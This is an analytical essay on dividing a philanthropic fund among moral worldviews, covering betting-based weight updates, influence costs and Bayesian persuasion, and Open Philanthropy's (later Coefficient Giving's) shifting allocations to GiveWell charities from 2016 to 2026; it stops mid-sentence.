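Worldviews often disagree about facts as well as values. When they do, the best advance agreement rewards whichever side predicts better. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a version of this for two parties, such as companies or states, who build a machine to act for both of them. The parties have different goals, and their beliefs differ even though each knows what the other believes.

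The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto optimal policy, one with no Pareto improvements left to make, must maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' expected values. Each party's expected value uses that party's own beliefs. It is itself a sum over everything the machine might observe, and each term includes the probability that the party gave to that observation. Once the machine has observed something, it can affect only the terms for that observation. In those terms, a party's goals count in proportion to

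starting weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to an event that then occurs. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the new weights are two thirds and one third. If the event had not occurred, the products would have been 0.1 and 0.3, and the new weights one quarter and three quarters.

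Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that kept the same weights whatever its sensors showed could not follow this policy, and anything it did instead would be worse for at least one of them.

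The best budget shares depend on these weights and on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of a worldview's budget does the same amount of extra good, the best shares equal the weights, so weights of two thirds and one third divide $100 million into $66.7 million and $33.3 million. If good grows with the square root of the budget, the worldview that predicted better should get $80 million. If returns don't diminish at all, it should get everything, as Alice does when the cake looks red.

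### Betting by the Kelly rule

Worldviews could reach the same result by betting. Under the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. A gambler who can bet on every possible outcome does this by staking on each one a fraction of their money equal to its probability.

Suppose two worldviews each bet $50 million on whether an event will happen, splitting the money according to their own probabilities. The first gives the event a probability of 0.8, so it stakes $40 million on the event happening and $10 million against. The second gives it 0.4, so it stakes $20 million on the event happening and $30 million against. They then divide the $100 million pot in proportion to what each staked on the actual outcome. If the event happens, the first receives $66.7 million and the second $33.3 million. If it doesn't, the first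 receives $25 million and the second $75 million. Both divisions match Critch's weights.

Repeated bets can make the shares very unequal. If the worldviews bet in this way on ten similar events and eight occurred, as the more confident side had forecast, the other side would be left with about 3.4 per cent of the money. A worldview whose supporters forecast badly could therefore lose nearly all its influence even if its moral claims were correct. The fund could limit these losses by letting each worldview bet only half of its original share, so that neither ever fell below $25 million. The representatives would gain less from their disagreements, but a fund that adopted proportional shares to protect plausible worldviews has good reason to accept that.

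Representatives may also misstate their beliefs, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. In the example, the representative who believes the probability is 0.8 changes the odds by betting. If they want to maximise the expected logarithm of their payout and the other side bets honestly, they do best by reporting a probability of about 0.69. The fund could reduce the problem by taking forecasts from people who will not spend the winnings.

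### Theories that predict the same things

This approach doesn't help when two worldviews disagree only about what matters. They give the same probability to everything the fund might observe, so each observation multiplies both weights by the same number and their ratio never changes. Critch derives this as a corollary, and the weights are then fixed, as they are in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

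Many moral disagreements involve no disagreement about what will happen. Someone who thinks hens matter as much as people and someone who thinks they don't matter at all can agree exactly on how many hens a campaign will spare. If they do, the result favours neither view. Lloyd's model gives every representative the factual beliefs that best fit the agent's evidence, so representatives can still insure one another or bet for leverage, but they have no factual disagreements to bet on. Karnofsky's worldviews contain empirical and methodological assumptions, so their representatives might have many such disagreements. But winning bets about pandemics would not show that a worldview is right about future generations.

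The limit has one possible exception, which arises when representatives who are certain of their own theories expect good arguments to favour the truth. In the earlier example of a fund about to study an argument, A's representative gave a probability of 0.8 that the argument would raise the fund's credence in A from 0.5 to 0.8, while B's representative gave 0.2. If they start with equal weights and bet on this, a rise leaves A with a weight of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which equals the fund's new credence. So if each theory's share equals its weight, the representatives would have chosen full tracking in advance.

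Critch discusses a similar reading, in which the weights act like beliefs about which set of values is correct, and suggests that a person whose weights shifted this way might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question. But Critch calls the link between how the world works and which values are right a fiction, used only as a device in the proof. Full tracking requires the link to be real, because if the argument were just as persuasive when A was false, the representatives would have nothing to bet on.

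### When the agent has changed its mind

A fund may have to honor an agreement after losing confidence in the worldview that the agreement benefits. Derek Parfit's best-known example of a promise that outlasts a change of mind, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), is about a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears his socialist ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

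Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel bound to the young man and refuse the older one. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) objects that the case is more complex than Parfit supposed, and that people might find his view of personal identity far harder to live by than he allowed. For one thing, the young man does not yet own the land, so if the person who inherits it will really be someone else, the young man is giving away another person's property.

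The nobleman expects his ideals to fade, probably because of wealth and middle age, but he doesn't expect to discover that they are wrong. If he instead found strong evidence that the gift would leave the peasants worse off, his younger self would presumably want the document revoked. A fund that had a credence of 0.6 in A wanted to do what was right and thought A was probably correct about what that was. Its earlier staff would have had no reason to make their successors keep that credence in the face of better arguments. They would have had a reason if they expected a bad influence, such as a donor who wanted the fund to drop an unpopular cause.

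In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Applied to a fund's past and present selves, this could justify gradual adjustment without appeal to noise or switching costs. Suppose each of these selves wants A's share to match its own credence in A, and its dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap. The share that minimizes their total weighted dissatisfaction is then a weighted average of their credences. If each self's weight is a fixed fraction smaller than the next one's, that average is the gradual rule.

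The proposal is more convincing for changes in taste or personal ideals than for changes in belief. People who have today's weather forecast don't average it with last week's just because they once believed the earlier one. A moral credence is at least partly a belief about what is right, so an old credence should lose its influence once the fund finds a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

Payments that one worldview has already made are harder to dismiss. Suppose that worldview A in the running fund gives worldview B $10 million a year in years 1 and 2, and in return B promises A $30 million in year 4 if a certain vaccine wins approval. In year 3 the fund's credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and in year 4 the vaccine wins approval. Lloyd thinks the fall in credence should shrink A's claim. If the claim shrinks in proportion to credence, A gets $15 million after giving up $20 million.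 If B pays in full, the fund spends $60 million that year by A's standards, even though it mostly rejects A.

The representatives could settle this in the contract by promising $30 million multiplied by the fund's credence in A in year 4 and divided by 0.6. Before the fund studied the arguments, it saw a one-in-three chance of a credence of 0.3 and a two-in-three chance of 0.75. If the vaccine's approval is independent of the fund's later credence, the payment on approval would be $15 million or $37.5 million, averaging $30 million. A's representative, who is certain of A and expects the arguments to support it, expects to receive $33.75 million, while B's representative expects to pay only $24.4 million. Both would prefer this to a fixed promise. The fund also wouldn't have to choose later between breaking an agreement and following a credence it no longer holds.

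### Who could enforce the agreement

Only the person bound by an agreement between their own moral theories can enforce it. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* suggests that the theories' representatives might keep their bargains out of self-interest. For example, a diner might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that permits eating factory-farmed meat and 0.4 in one that condemns it as seriously wrong. The first theory's representative could insist on meat, but the second's might then refuse to cooperate on something the first cares about more. They therefore agree on salad now and perhaps some extra charity work later. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate for the same reason.

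This threat has little force when the fund most depends on it. If the diner's credence in the weaker theory drops from 0.4 to 0.02, that theory's representative has almost nothing left to withhold. The refusal is also metaphorical, because the same diner acts for both theories and can skip the charity work without retaliation.

Organisations have more options, because different people can speak for different worldviews and a central body can move money between them. The Rethink Priorities researchers point out that a single funder such as Open Philanthropy has such a body, while small donors who shift their own time and money do not. They also describe two ways a worldview could default on a wager. A worldview that loses a bet about the pace of AI may also lose its donors and have nothing to pay with. Or it may have the money but face a new pandemic threat that seems, by its own standards,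 far more important than repaying a debt to global health. Putting the stakes into a shared fund beforehand would prevent both.

At Open Philanthropy, however, the central body could also change its mind. Karnofsky's 2018 update left the final decision about shares to the funders of Good Ventures, who would have enforced any agreement but were also the people most able to abandon it. To bind themselves, they would have needed someone in the position of the nobleman's wife, such as a separate foundation that held the staked money and released it on stated conditions. The gain would be modest and the drawback large, since the foundation might have to refuse to change the terms even when the change would be better according to every worldview.

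An outside holder of the money would also need a condition it could check. In Karnofsky's example, the money moves when the risk of collapse seems to pass X per cent, but nobody can observe that risk. The staff who know most about it mostly work for the worldview that gains from a high estimate, which raises Ngo's worry about borrowers who judge for themselves when to repay. A fund could instead use a measurable event, such as a laboratory leak that kills more than a stated number of people, or the median estimate of forecasters it does not employ. Either measure would capture only part of the risk that matters under the long-term worldview, so the fund would have to keep the stakes small enough that a misleading result did little harm.

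## Spending to change future credences

Under full tracking, representatives are tempted not only to overstate a risk but to influence anything else that affects the fund's credences. Suppose a fund spends $100 million a year and has nine years left. Each 0.01 of credence is worth $1 million a year, or $9 million in all. If worldview A's representative can spend $5 million to permanently raise the fund's credence in A by 0.02, A receives an extra $18 million, for a net gain of $13 million, and B loses $18 million.

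B's representative has the same option. The table gives each side's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| | B's representative does nothing | B's representative spends $5m |
|---|---|---|
| A's representative does nothing | A 0, B 0 | A −18, B +13 |
| A's representative spends $5m | A +13, B −18 | A −5, B −5 |

Each representative is $13 million better off spending, whatever the other side does, so both spend. The effects cancel, so the shares don't change and the two sides have wasted $10 million. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term "influence costs" for the effort people put into swaying a decision maker and the bad decisions that result from that effort or from attempts to prevent it.

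The return depends on how long the change lasts. If half of the remaining effect wears off each year, the $5 million returns only about $4 million. Under full tracking, spending on lasting influence, such as a new research institute, therefore returns much more than spending on brief influence, such as a persuasive dinner. Gradual adjustment does little to weaken the incentive to buy lasting influence, because with k = 0.5 a permanent change still returns about $16 million.

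A sensible fund would discount arguments from interested parties, but this need not stop the spending. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, describes a manager who must rely on a signal that a colleague can distort at some cost. The manager predicts the distortion and corrects for it exactly. The colleague distorts the signal anyway, because the manager will make the correction either way. Likewise, if the fund expects A's representative to inflate A's credence by 0.02 and subtracts 0.02, spending $5 million gains A nothing, but saving it would cost A $18 million. In Powell's model, the colleague also distorts the signal more when it is more informative, because the manager then gives it more weight. A therefore has more reason to spend money on influencing a fund that takes evidence seriously than one that ignores it.

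### How money reaches beliefs

A's representative could begin by paying for research, and would not need to corrupt anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies choose honest researchers whose views and methods already suit them, and then don't interfere with their work. A's representative could do the same with moral philosophers, who would write sincerely but add to the number of papers supporting A.

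Hiring works similarly if the fund uses the median of its staff's credences, as in Karnofsky's 2018 process, although there the medians only informed the decision. Suppose nine people have credences in A of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and so on up to 0.80, so the median is 0.60. If A's programme hires two people with a credence of 0.90, the median rises to 0.65. Under full tracking, that would be worth $45 million over nine years, although nobody changed their mind or misreported their view. Larger programmes hire more people, so a worldview with a large share could keep it partly through hiring.

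The arguments that reach the fund also matter. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated scientists who compare a well-understood treatment with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends the policy makers genuine results, but only those that favour the old treatment. Under many settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

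The simulated policy makers followed Bayes' rule, but they did not allow for the propagandist's selection of results, and they received some results twice. A fund that knows who compiled its reading list could do better. It would still struggle to determine what the list omits, especially in moral philosophy, where nobody can say what an unbiased sample of arguments would look like.

Influence over future credences is hardest to notice when it consists of leaving a study unfunded. Evidence that forecasts about the distant future almost always fail would lower credence in a worldview focused on the long term, so that worldview's representative has a reason to spend research money on other questions. Anyone reviewing the fund's spending would see only worthwhile projects.

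Research on social media gives some idea of how far selective support can reach. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Only 21 per cent of authors had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' rules would require them to disclose, but 49 per cent of the articles had at least one such author. The best-supported tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total years of industry funding and collaboration. Ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and scarce in work on platform dynamics. That pattern would suit the companies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that industry money caused it.

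There seems to be no documented case of people inside a philanthropic organisation spending money on behalf of one worldview to change the organisation's credences. The incentive to do so is therefore inferred from the rule for dividing resources, not observed. Evidence from industry is a weak guide to philanthropy, because a company profits from a favourable finding whether or not it is true, while most people who work on a cause at a foundation would presumably want to know if they were wrong.

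However, a funder can influence its own evidence without intending to. In 2018 Karnofsky gave several reasons for putting more weight on the long-term worldview. One was that it was disproportionately popular among the people who seemed most thoughtful about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He also listed the movement's long-term work among the things that the long-term share might fund. A funder that supports this work pays some of the people whose opinions it counts as evidence. The money may not have changed anyone's opinion, but the funder has a reason to put less weight on their agreement.

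### Telling inquiry from manipulation

A coherent fund expects an honest study to leave its credence in a worldview unchanged on average. If a fund expects a study to raise that credence on average, the study may be biased or the fund's probabilities may be incoherent.

Bernhard Salow used the phrase "intentionally biased inquiry" for arranging one's evidence to reach a belief one wants. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) gives a fanciful example in which a woman finds a lump in her neck that may be cancer and has someone make 100 copies of her, all with benign lumps. If she then reasons that she is probably one of the copies, she will feel reassured, although making the copies had no bearing on her health. Schwarz concludes that she should keep her earlier belief. Similarly, a fund that lets A's representative choose its seminar speakers should not become more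 confident in A merely because most of them defended it.

The self-certain delegate complicates this, because someone certain of A expects even honest evidence to favour A. Suppose a $5 million study is equally likely to move the fund's credence in A from 0.5 to 0.6 or to 0.4. The fund expects no change on average. A's representative thinks the chance of a rise is 0.6, and so expects a credence of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, a gain of 0.02, worth the same $18 million as before. B's representative expects the same gain for B, so each would gladly pay half the cost of the study.

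This suggests a test. If both representatives would pay for a project before seeing the results, it is probably honest inquiry, whereas only one of them would pay for a slanted seminar programme. But the test is too strict for arguments that already exist. If A's representative knows a strong argument that the fund has not heard, they can predict its effect, and B's representative would not pay to have it presented, even though presenting it would not be dishonest.

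The fund can ask of an argument whether it would still accept the resulting change in its credences after learning how the argument reached it. A valid proof is still valid if A's representative paid for it, but ten favourable studies are much weaker evidence once the fund learns that someone chose them from forty.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who reports a study honestly and in full can still gain by choosing its design. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report everything the investigation finds.

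With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with a less precise investigation, which points to guilt for all guilty defendants and three-sevenths of innocent ones. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. When it does, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of the time, although she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

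The judge's beliefs are still right on average, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes abruptly at 0.5. He loses nothing when her probability of guilt falls from 0.3 to 0, since she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

Full tracking has no such jump. With nine years left, A's budget is $900 million multiplied by the fund's later credence in A. Suppose a study leaves that credence at c₁ with probability p and at c₂ otherwise. A's expected budget is then $900 million × [pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂], and for a coherent fund the bracketed part always equals its present credence. If A's representative uses the same prior as the fund, the representative can expect no gain from any study and loses what the study costs.

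Such a representative might even pay to prevent a study. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that someone supplying information does best to reveal nothing when each further increase in the audience's credence benefits them less than the last. A representative whose projects have diminishing returns is in this position, as in the earlier example of a budget about to change from 50 to either 80 or 20.

### How bands and cut-offs reward the designer

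With a rebalancing band, a worldview's representative can again gain by choosing a study's design, as the prosecutor could. Suppose the fund's credence in A and A's share are both 0.6, and the share moves only as far as needed to stay within 0.1 of the credence. A's representative designs a study with a five-in-six chance of lowering the credence to 0.55 and a one-in-six chance of raising it to 0.85. The credence still averages 0.6, as it must. But A's share stays at 0.6 if the credence falls and increases to 0.75 if the credence rises, so it averages 0.625. The study brings A an expected $22.5 million over nine years, even if the fund understands what the representative is doing.

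If the fund moves the share all the way to the credence whenever it leaves the band, the gain grows to $37.5 million. If the fund instead keeps the ordinary band but fully resets every share after three years, the expected gain drops from $22.5 million to $7.5 million. B's representative can use the same strategy with a study that will probably raise the credence in A slightly but has a small chance of lowering it a lot.

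A minimum share creates a similar opportunity. Suppose the fund gives nothing to any worldview with a credence below 0.05, and a small worldview has a credence of 0.04. Its representative would want a study with a four-in-five chance of raising the credence to 0.05 and a one-in-five chance of lowering it to 0. The study would raise the worldview's expected share from nothing to 0.04, or $36 million over nine years. Parties to Karnofsky's deal about the risk of collapse would gain in the same way from studies designed carefully around its X and Y thresholds.

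The result for proportional shares also requires everyone to start from the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, find that when people openly disagree and there are at least three possibilities, whoever designs the study can almost always expect to gain. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit will be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat expects 1.7 and the politician only 1.1, so the politician expects that a test that fully revealed the benefit would discourage the bureaucrat. The politician can instead order a test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. The politician is 90 per cent sure that it isn't, and learning this would raise the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.83, so the politician expects the estimate to average 1.8 after the test. Similarly, staff who privately think their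 fund overrates their cause could still find a study likely to make the fund overrate it further.

Imperfect updating creates another opportunity to gain by influencing credences. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers people who respond to evidence in the right direction but not far enough. It shows that someone whose payoff is proportional to such a person's belief can gain by supplying evidence in stages.

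Suppose a fund has a credence of 0.5 in A and moves only halfway towards the credence the evidence supports. A conclusive study moves it to 0.75 or 0.25, which still averages 0.5. A's representative repeats the study only if the result favoured A, and the fund then moves halfway again, to 0.875. The average is now 0.5625, which would be worth about $56 million.

Gradual adjustment of shares resembles this kind of slow updating, but it has the same weakness only if the fund treats the smoothed figure as its credence. If the fund also keeps an unsmoothed record of its credence, repeating a conclusive study changes nothing, because the first study already fully updated that record.

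### What the safeguards cost

Fixed shares remove the return on influence, but they also remove the reward for learning. Neither representative would help pay for the honest $5 million study, since its result could not change their budgets, and the fund could not use it to move money towards the worldview more likely to be true. In the earlier example of shares moving to 80 and 20, fixing them meant that the true worldview achieved, on average, about an eighth less than it could have. This loss seems too large to accept to prevent a problem that nobody has documented in philanthropy.

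Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar trade-off in universities that make each school live on its own revenue. Professors can still complain that another school has more money, but they gain less by complaining because the money can't easily be moved. But the university also leaves useful information unused and forgoes worthwhile transfers between schools. Milgrom and Roberts add that a promise to ignore attempts at influence is hard to keep, since the centre will want to act on good information once it has it. Representatives who expect the fund to reopen its fixed shares will keep trying to influence it. They will try hardest before the fund first sets the shares, when a change of 0.02 affects every year of spending.

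A delay before acting on a new credence keeps some of the reward for learning. If the fund waits three years, the return on a permanent change of 0.02 falls from $18 million to $12 million. Spending $5 million on influence would stop paying for itself only if the delay exceeded six and a half years. A delay works better against influence that fades, provided the fund measures its credence again at the end. If half the effect wears off each year, only 0.0025 of the 0.02 is left after three years. But a delay also postpones the fund's response to real discoveries. In the running example, a three-year delay would have cost B the same amount as keeping shares fixed.

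The fund could also pay for research on the worldviews from a common pool before dividing the rest. In 2018 Karnofsky was open to spending significant sums on research into the relative merits of the worldviews and their assumptions, although he expected to find few such opportunities at first. He also suggested possibly helping relevant academic fields to grow. He favored such spending because he thought good decisions about the allocation were very valuable. Common funding would also keep the representatives from designing the studies, though concern about their influence was not his reason.

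At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a $5 million study funded this way costs A $3 million and B $2 million. The worldviews' representatives would then try to influence whoever runs the pool instead, and that person may have to choose from researchers whose careers the representatives have already supported. A's representative could also keep funding separate studies. Banning these would be awkward because much research has two uses. For example, a study of whether fish feel pain helps an animal welfare programme choose its grants, and may also change the fund's credence in the worldview behind the programme.

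Adversarial review would let B's representative criticise A's studies, and the reverse. The review has to happen before a study begins, because the prosecutor reports every finding truthfully and a reviewer who reads only the final report will find no fault with it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major biomedical journals consider only clinical trials registered before any patients enrol, and a fund could impose a similar rule. Review takes staff time on both sides, favours whoever argues better, and lets a representative obstruct a study whose results might go against their side. Giving each side equal time can also mislead. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to report a scientific dispute fairly can unintentionally have the same effect on public belief as a propagandist. A fund runs this risk if it hears one case for each worldview when nearly all the good arguments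 support one of them.

Finally, the fund can give the decision to someone who runs none of the programmes. Karnofsky's proposal did this by leaving the final decision to the funders of Good Ventures, who would read summaries of the staff's judgements. Funders have no programme budget to protect, and they can refuse to move money when a change in the medians looks suspicious. However, they know less than the specialists and depend on them for information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for facts about military spending. Congress knows that the services have reasons to distort those facts, but it cannot distinguish rivalry and career ambition from concern for national security.

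Karnofsky wanted the summaries to include the staff's most important disagreements as well as the medians. This would show the funders where B's staff think A's staff have exaggerated. But the funders would then have to spend time judging those disputes themselves, and Good Ventures attributed its exits in 2024 to its leaders' limited attention.

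## How one large funder revised its shares, 2016 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has divided its money among worldviews for about ten years. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation has revised its allocations many times and has usually explained why. Most of the explanations are about how much money it had or what the money could achieve. In these explanations, it has seldom mentioned a change in moral credence and has never quantified one.

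### Diversifying without fixed shares, 2016

Karnofsky's original case for worldview diversification set no shares. Open Philanthropy would put money into a cause until returns fell steeply, or until the money could clearly do more elsewhere. He guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would fund the best opportunities in fields such as farm animal welfare.

Besides diminishing returns, Karnofsky appealed to an agreement that people with different values might make before they knew which of them would be rich. Anyone who became much richer than the rest would spend some money on the others' favourite causes. If returns diminish as fast as he thought, the rich person would give up about half of what they could have achieved, and the others would gain far more.

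Karnofsky also argued from the prospect that credences would change. He thought it very possible that ten years later one worldview would look much stronger than the others, and that it would not be his best guess of 2016. If Open Philanthropy already had staff and knowledge in several fields, it could expand quickly in the right one. This is a good reason to keep a minimum budget in every plausible field but a weaker reason for proportional shares, since a small team costs about the same whether the credence behind it is 0.1 or 0.4.

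### The plan of 2018

In the 2018 update Karnofsky named three main worldviews. One judged grants by their effect on the long-term future. The other two looked at roughly the next 50 years, and differed over whether animals counted. He expected to recommend the following:

- at least 50 per cent of all available capital for long-term causes;
- about 10 per cent for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that does not rest on exotic or speculative claims;
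- at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research;
- a substantial but unspecified amount for farm animals.

Karnofsky said that over the previous three years he had come to give the long-term worldview substantially more weight, partly because it was popular among thoughtful effective altruists. He also gave three other reasons. He put the chance that a surviving civilisation would become vast and overwhelmingly good at easily over 10 per cent. He thought it about as likely that he would eventually decide that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. And he had found important, neglected work that could reduce the risks. Only the second of these three reasons is a moral credence, and his own intuitions still leaned against the long-term worldview.

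A share of at least half therefore did not imply a credence of at least half, and readers could not have worked out the credence even from the exact share. Karnofsky considered a case with credences of 80 and 20 per cent in which the less credible worldview, if correct, offered opportunities 1,000 times as good. He thought that worldview should get more than its credence alone would give it, but not everything, even though maximising expected value might require that. The long-term share was a compromise of this kind, and he also thought fairness agreements would favour it.

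The 10 per cent for straightforward charity was meant to stay fixed when credences changed. Karnofsky wanted it to be large enough to show a serious commitment, but no larger. He thought 1 per cent would be too little and 50 per cent too much. In practice the money would go to programmes that GiveWell recommended. He divided it into 5 per cent of each year's giving and 5 per cent of all capital, which happen to match the annual and lifetime methods of accounting. GiveWell could spend the second share early or late, and chose to spend it fairly quickly. After some deductions and a check against the previous year's figure, its top charities received $75 million for 2017.

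### The funding bar

The 2018 plan also gave up on one standard for all grants. Each worldview would have its own funding bar: the funder would compare a possible grant with the weakest one it was already willing to make under that worldview.

For global health and wellbeing, Open Philanthropy expresses the bar as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000. Berger and Oehlsen explained that a grant meets a bar of 2,000x if it saves a year of healthy life for about $50, or if each dollar raises four people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year.

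The bar falls when the portfolio has more money to spend, and rises when it has less or when better projects turn up. A lower credence in the worldviews behind the portfolio would also raise the bar, by reducing the portfolio's share, so readers can't tell from a change in the bar alone what caused it.

Small changes in the bar can have large effects on GiveWell's funding from Open Philanthropy, partly because GiveWell has other donors. Suppose the other donors give $307 million, as they did in 2024, Open Philanthropy adds $175 million, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If the bar halves, the total should double from $482 million to $964 million. If the other donors give the same amount, Open Philanthropy has to give $657 million, almost four times as much as before. Open Philanthropy thinks returns to GiveWell's programmes diminish more slowly than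 this, which would make the increase even larger.

The allocations have in fact swung widely:

| Decision | For GiveWell's recommendations | Funding bar | Main stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $75m | Not stated | A planned share of about 10 per cent |
| November 2021 | $300m for 2021 | Set by GiveWell's programmes | Faster giving overall |
| July 2022 | $350m for 2022, instead of $500m | 1,100–1,200x | Fall in assets |
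| 2023 | $300m over three years | Just over 2,000x | Assets, new opportunities, a review of the split |
| December 2025 | $175m for 2026 | About 2,000x | New comparison of cost-effectiveness |
| July 2026 | $1bn for 2026 | About 1,000x | Expected future funding |
| November 2026 | $3.5bn more for 2027–28 | Not stated | Funders' wish to spend faster |

### Falling assets and the cut of 2023

The $300 million that Berger (2021) announced was three times the amount for 2020. GiveWell later recalled that Open Philanthropy had also tentatively planned to give $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023. Berger said in advance that a material change in Open Philanthropy's assets might change the plan, but modest swings in GiveWell's other fundraising would not. This condition resembles a rebalancing band that responds to assets instead of credences.

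The funder's assets fell about 40 per cent between the end of 2021 and July 2022, according to Open Philanthropy (2022), so it allocated less to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2022 than it had planned. The new allocation of $350 million was still $50 million more than in 2021. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, attributed this increase largely to GiveWell's success in finding cost-effective programmes.

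The 2023 commitment cut the annual amount to $100 million because Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for how much good a grant must do per dollar. Berger and Oehlsen attributed the higher bar partly to assets, which were still down by about a third. New programmes, such as those on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, had also found more cost-effective grants, which raised the standard a grant had to meet to be funded from a given budget. Finally, a review of the split between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks had led Open Philanthropy to expect to spend less on global health and wellbeing than it had planned.

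*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes that review, which began at the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy concluded that the case for spending the next dollar on catastrophic risks had become stronger. Many global health grants were close to the bar, so a fall in assets ruled out more of them. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, had collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and now thought the field would receive less than half the philanthropic money it had forecast. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, each extra dollar would do more than twice as much good as under the earlier forecast.

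The collapse changed the opportunities in the field but did not make the field's moral assumptions any more credible. By moving money in response, Open Philanthropy acted at least partly like a funder that maximises expected value rather than one that follows the proportional rule.

The review's remaining consideration, the rapid advance of AI, is harder to classify because it bears on both opportunities and credences. It led Berger to expect AI to change the world more than he had thought, and so to place more value on avoiding bad outcomes. Someone already committed to reducing catastrophic risks would conclude that each dollar could do more, which is a change in opportunities. But Berger had spent most of his career there on global health, and had at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. A sceptic who comes to accept a worldview's main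 factual premise should also raise his credence in that worldview.

Open Philanthropy set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks over the following few years, if it could find good enough grants. It did not publish a new percentage. Berger said only that the plans for both portfolios remained within the range it had given over the years.

In March 2023 the review delayed the organisation's search for someone to lead its work on lead exposure, which harms children's development in many poorer countries. The organisation waited because it didn't know what budget the review would leave, and gave the work its own budget line six months later. Berger regretted this and earlier delays. A funder that often reviews its shares may delay new programmes even when the shares end up unchanged.

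One earlier grant shows a cheaper way to prepare for a change. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when the Future Fund made money for catastrophic risks seem plentiful. It agreed beforehand with the recipient, Effective Ventures, to ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough. After the Future Fund collapsed and Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants, it asked for the sale. Berger regretted the damage to other people's reputations, but did not think a grant was a mistake just because it missed a later bar. He argued that if a funder's expected funding halves and all its past grants still meet the new bar, it was spending too cautiously before.

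### A new exchange rate, December 2025

GiveWell had not expected the support to continue past 2025, but Coefficient Giving renewed it early and raised it to $175 million for 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the most important reason was a change in how it converted GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates into its own.

The two organisations had compared their estimates for a new sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in a 2022 sample. Many of these grants funded policy work and research with uncertain results, and GiveWell tends to be more sceptical of such work. Coefficient Giving weighted both sets of researchers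 equally and so raised its correction in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6.

It also revised its estimate of how much of the benefit from GiveWell's grants comes through better health, from 50 to 77 per cent. Coefficient Giving puts 25 per cent more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, so this raised the conversion a little further. The combined change is

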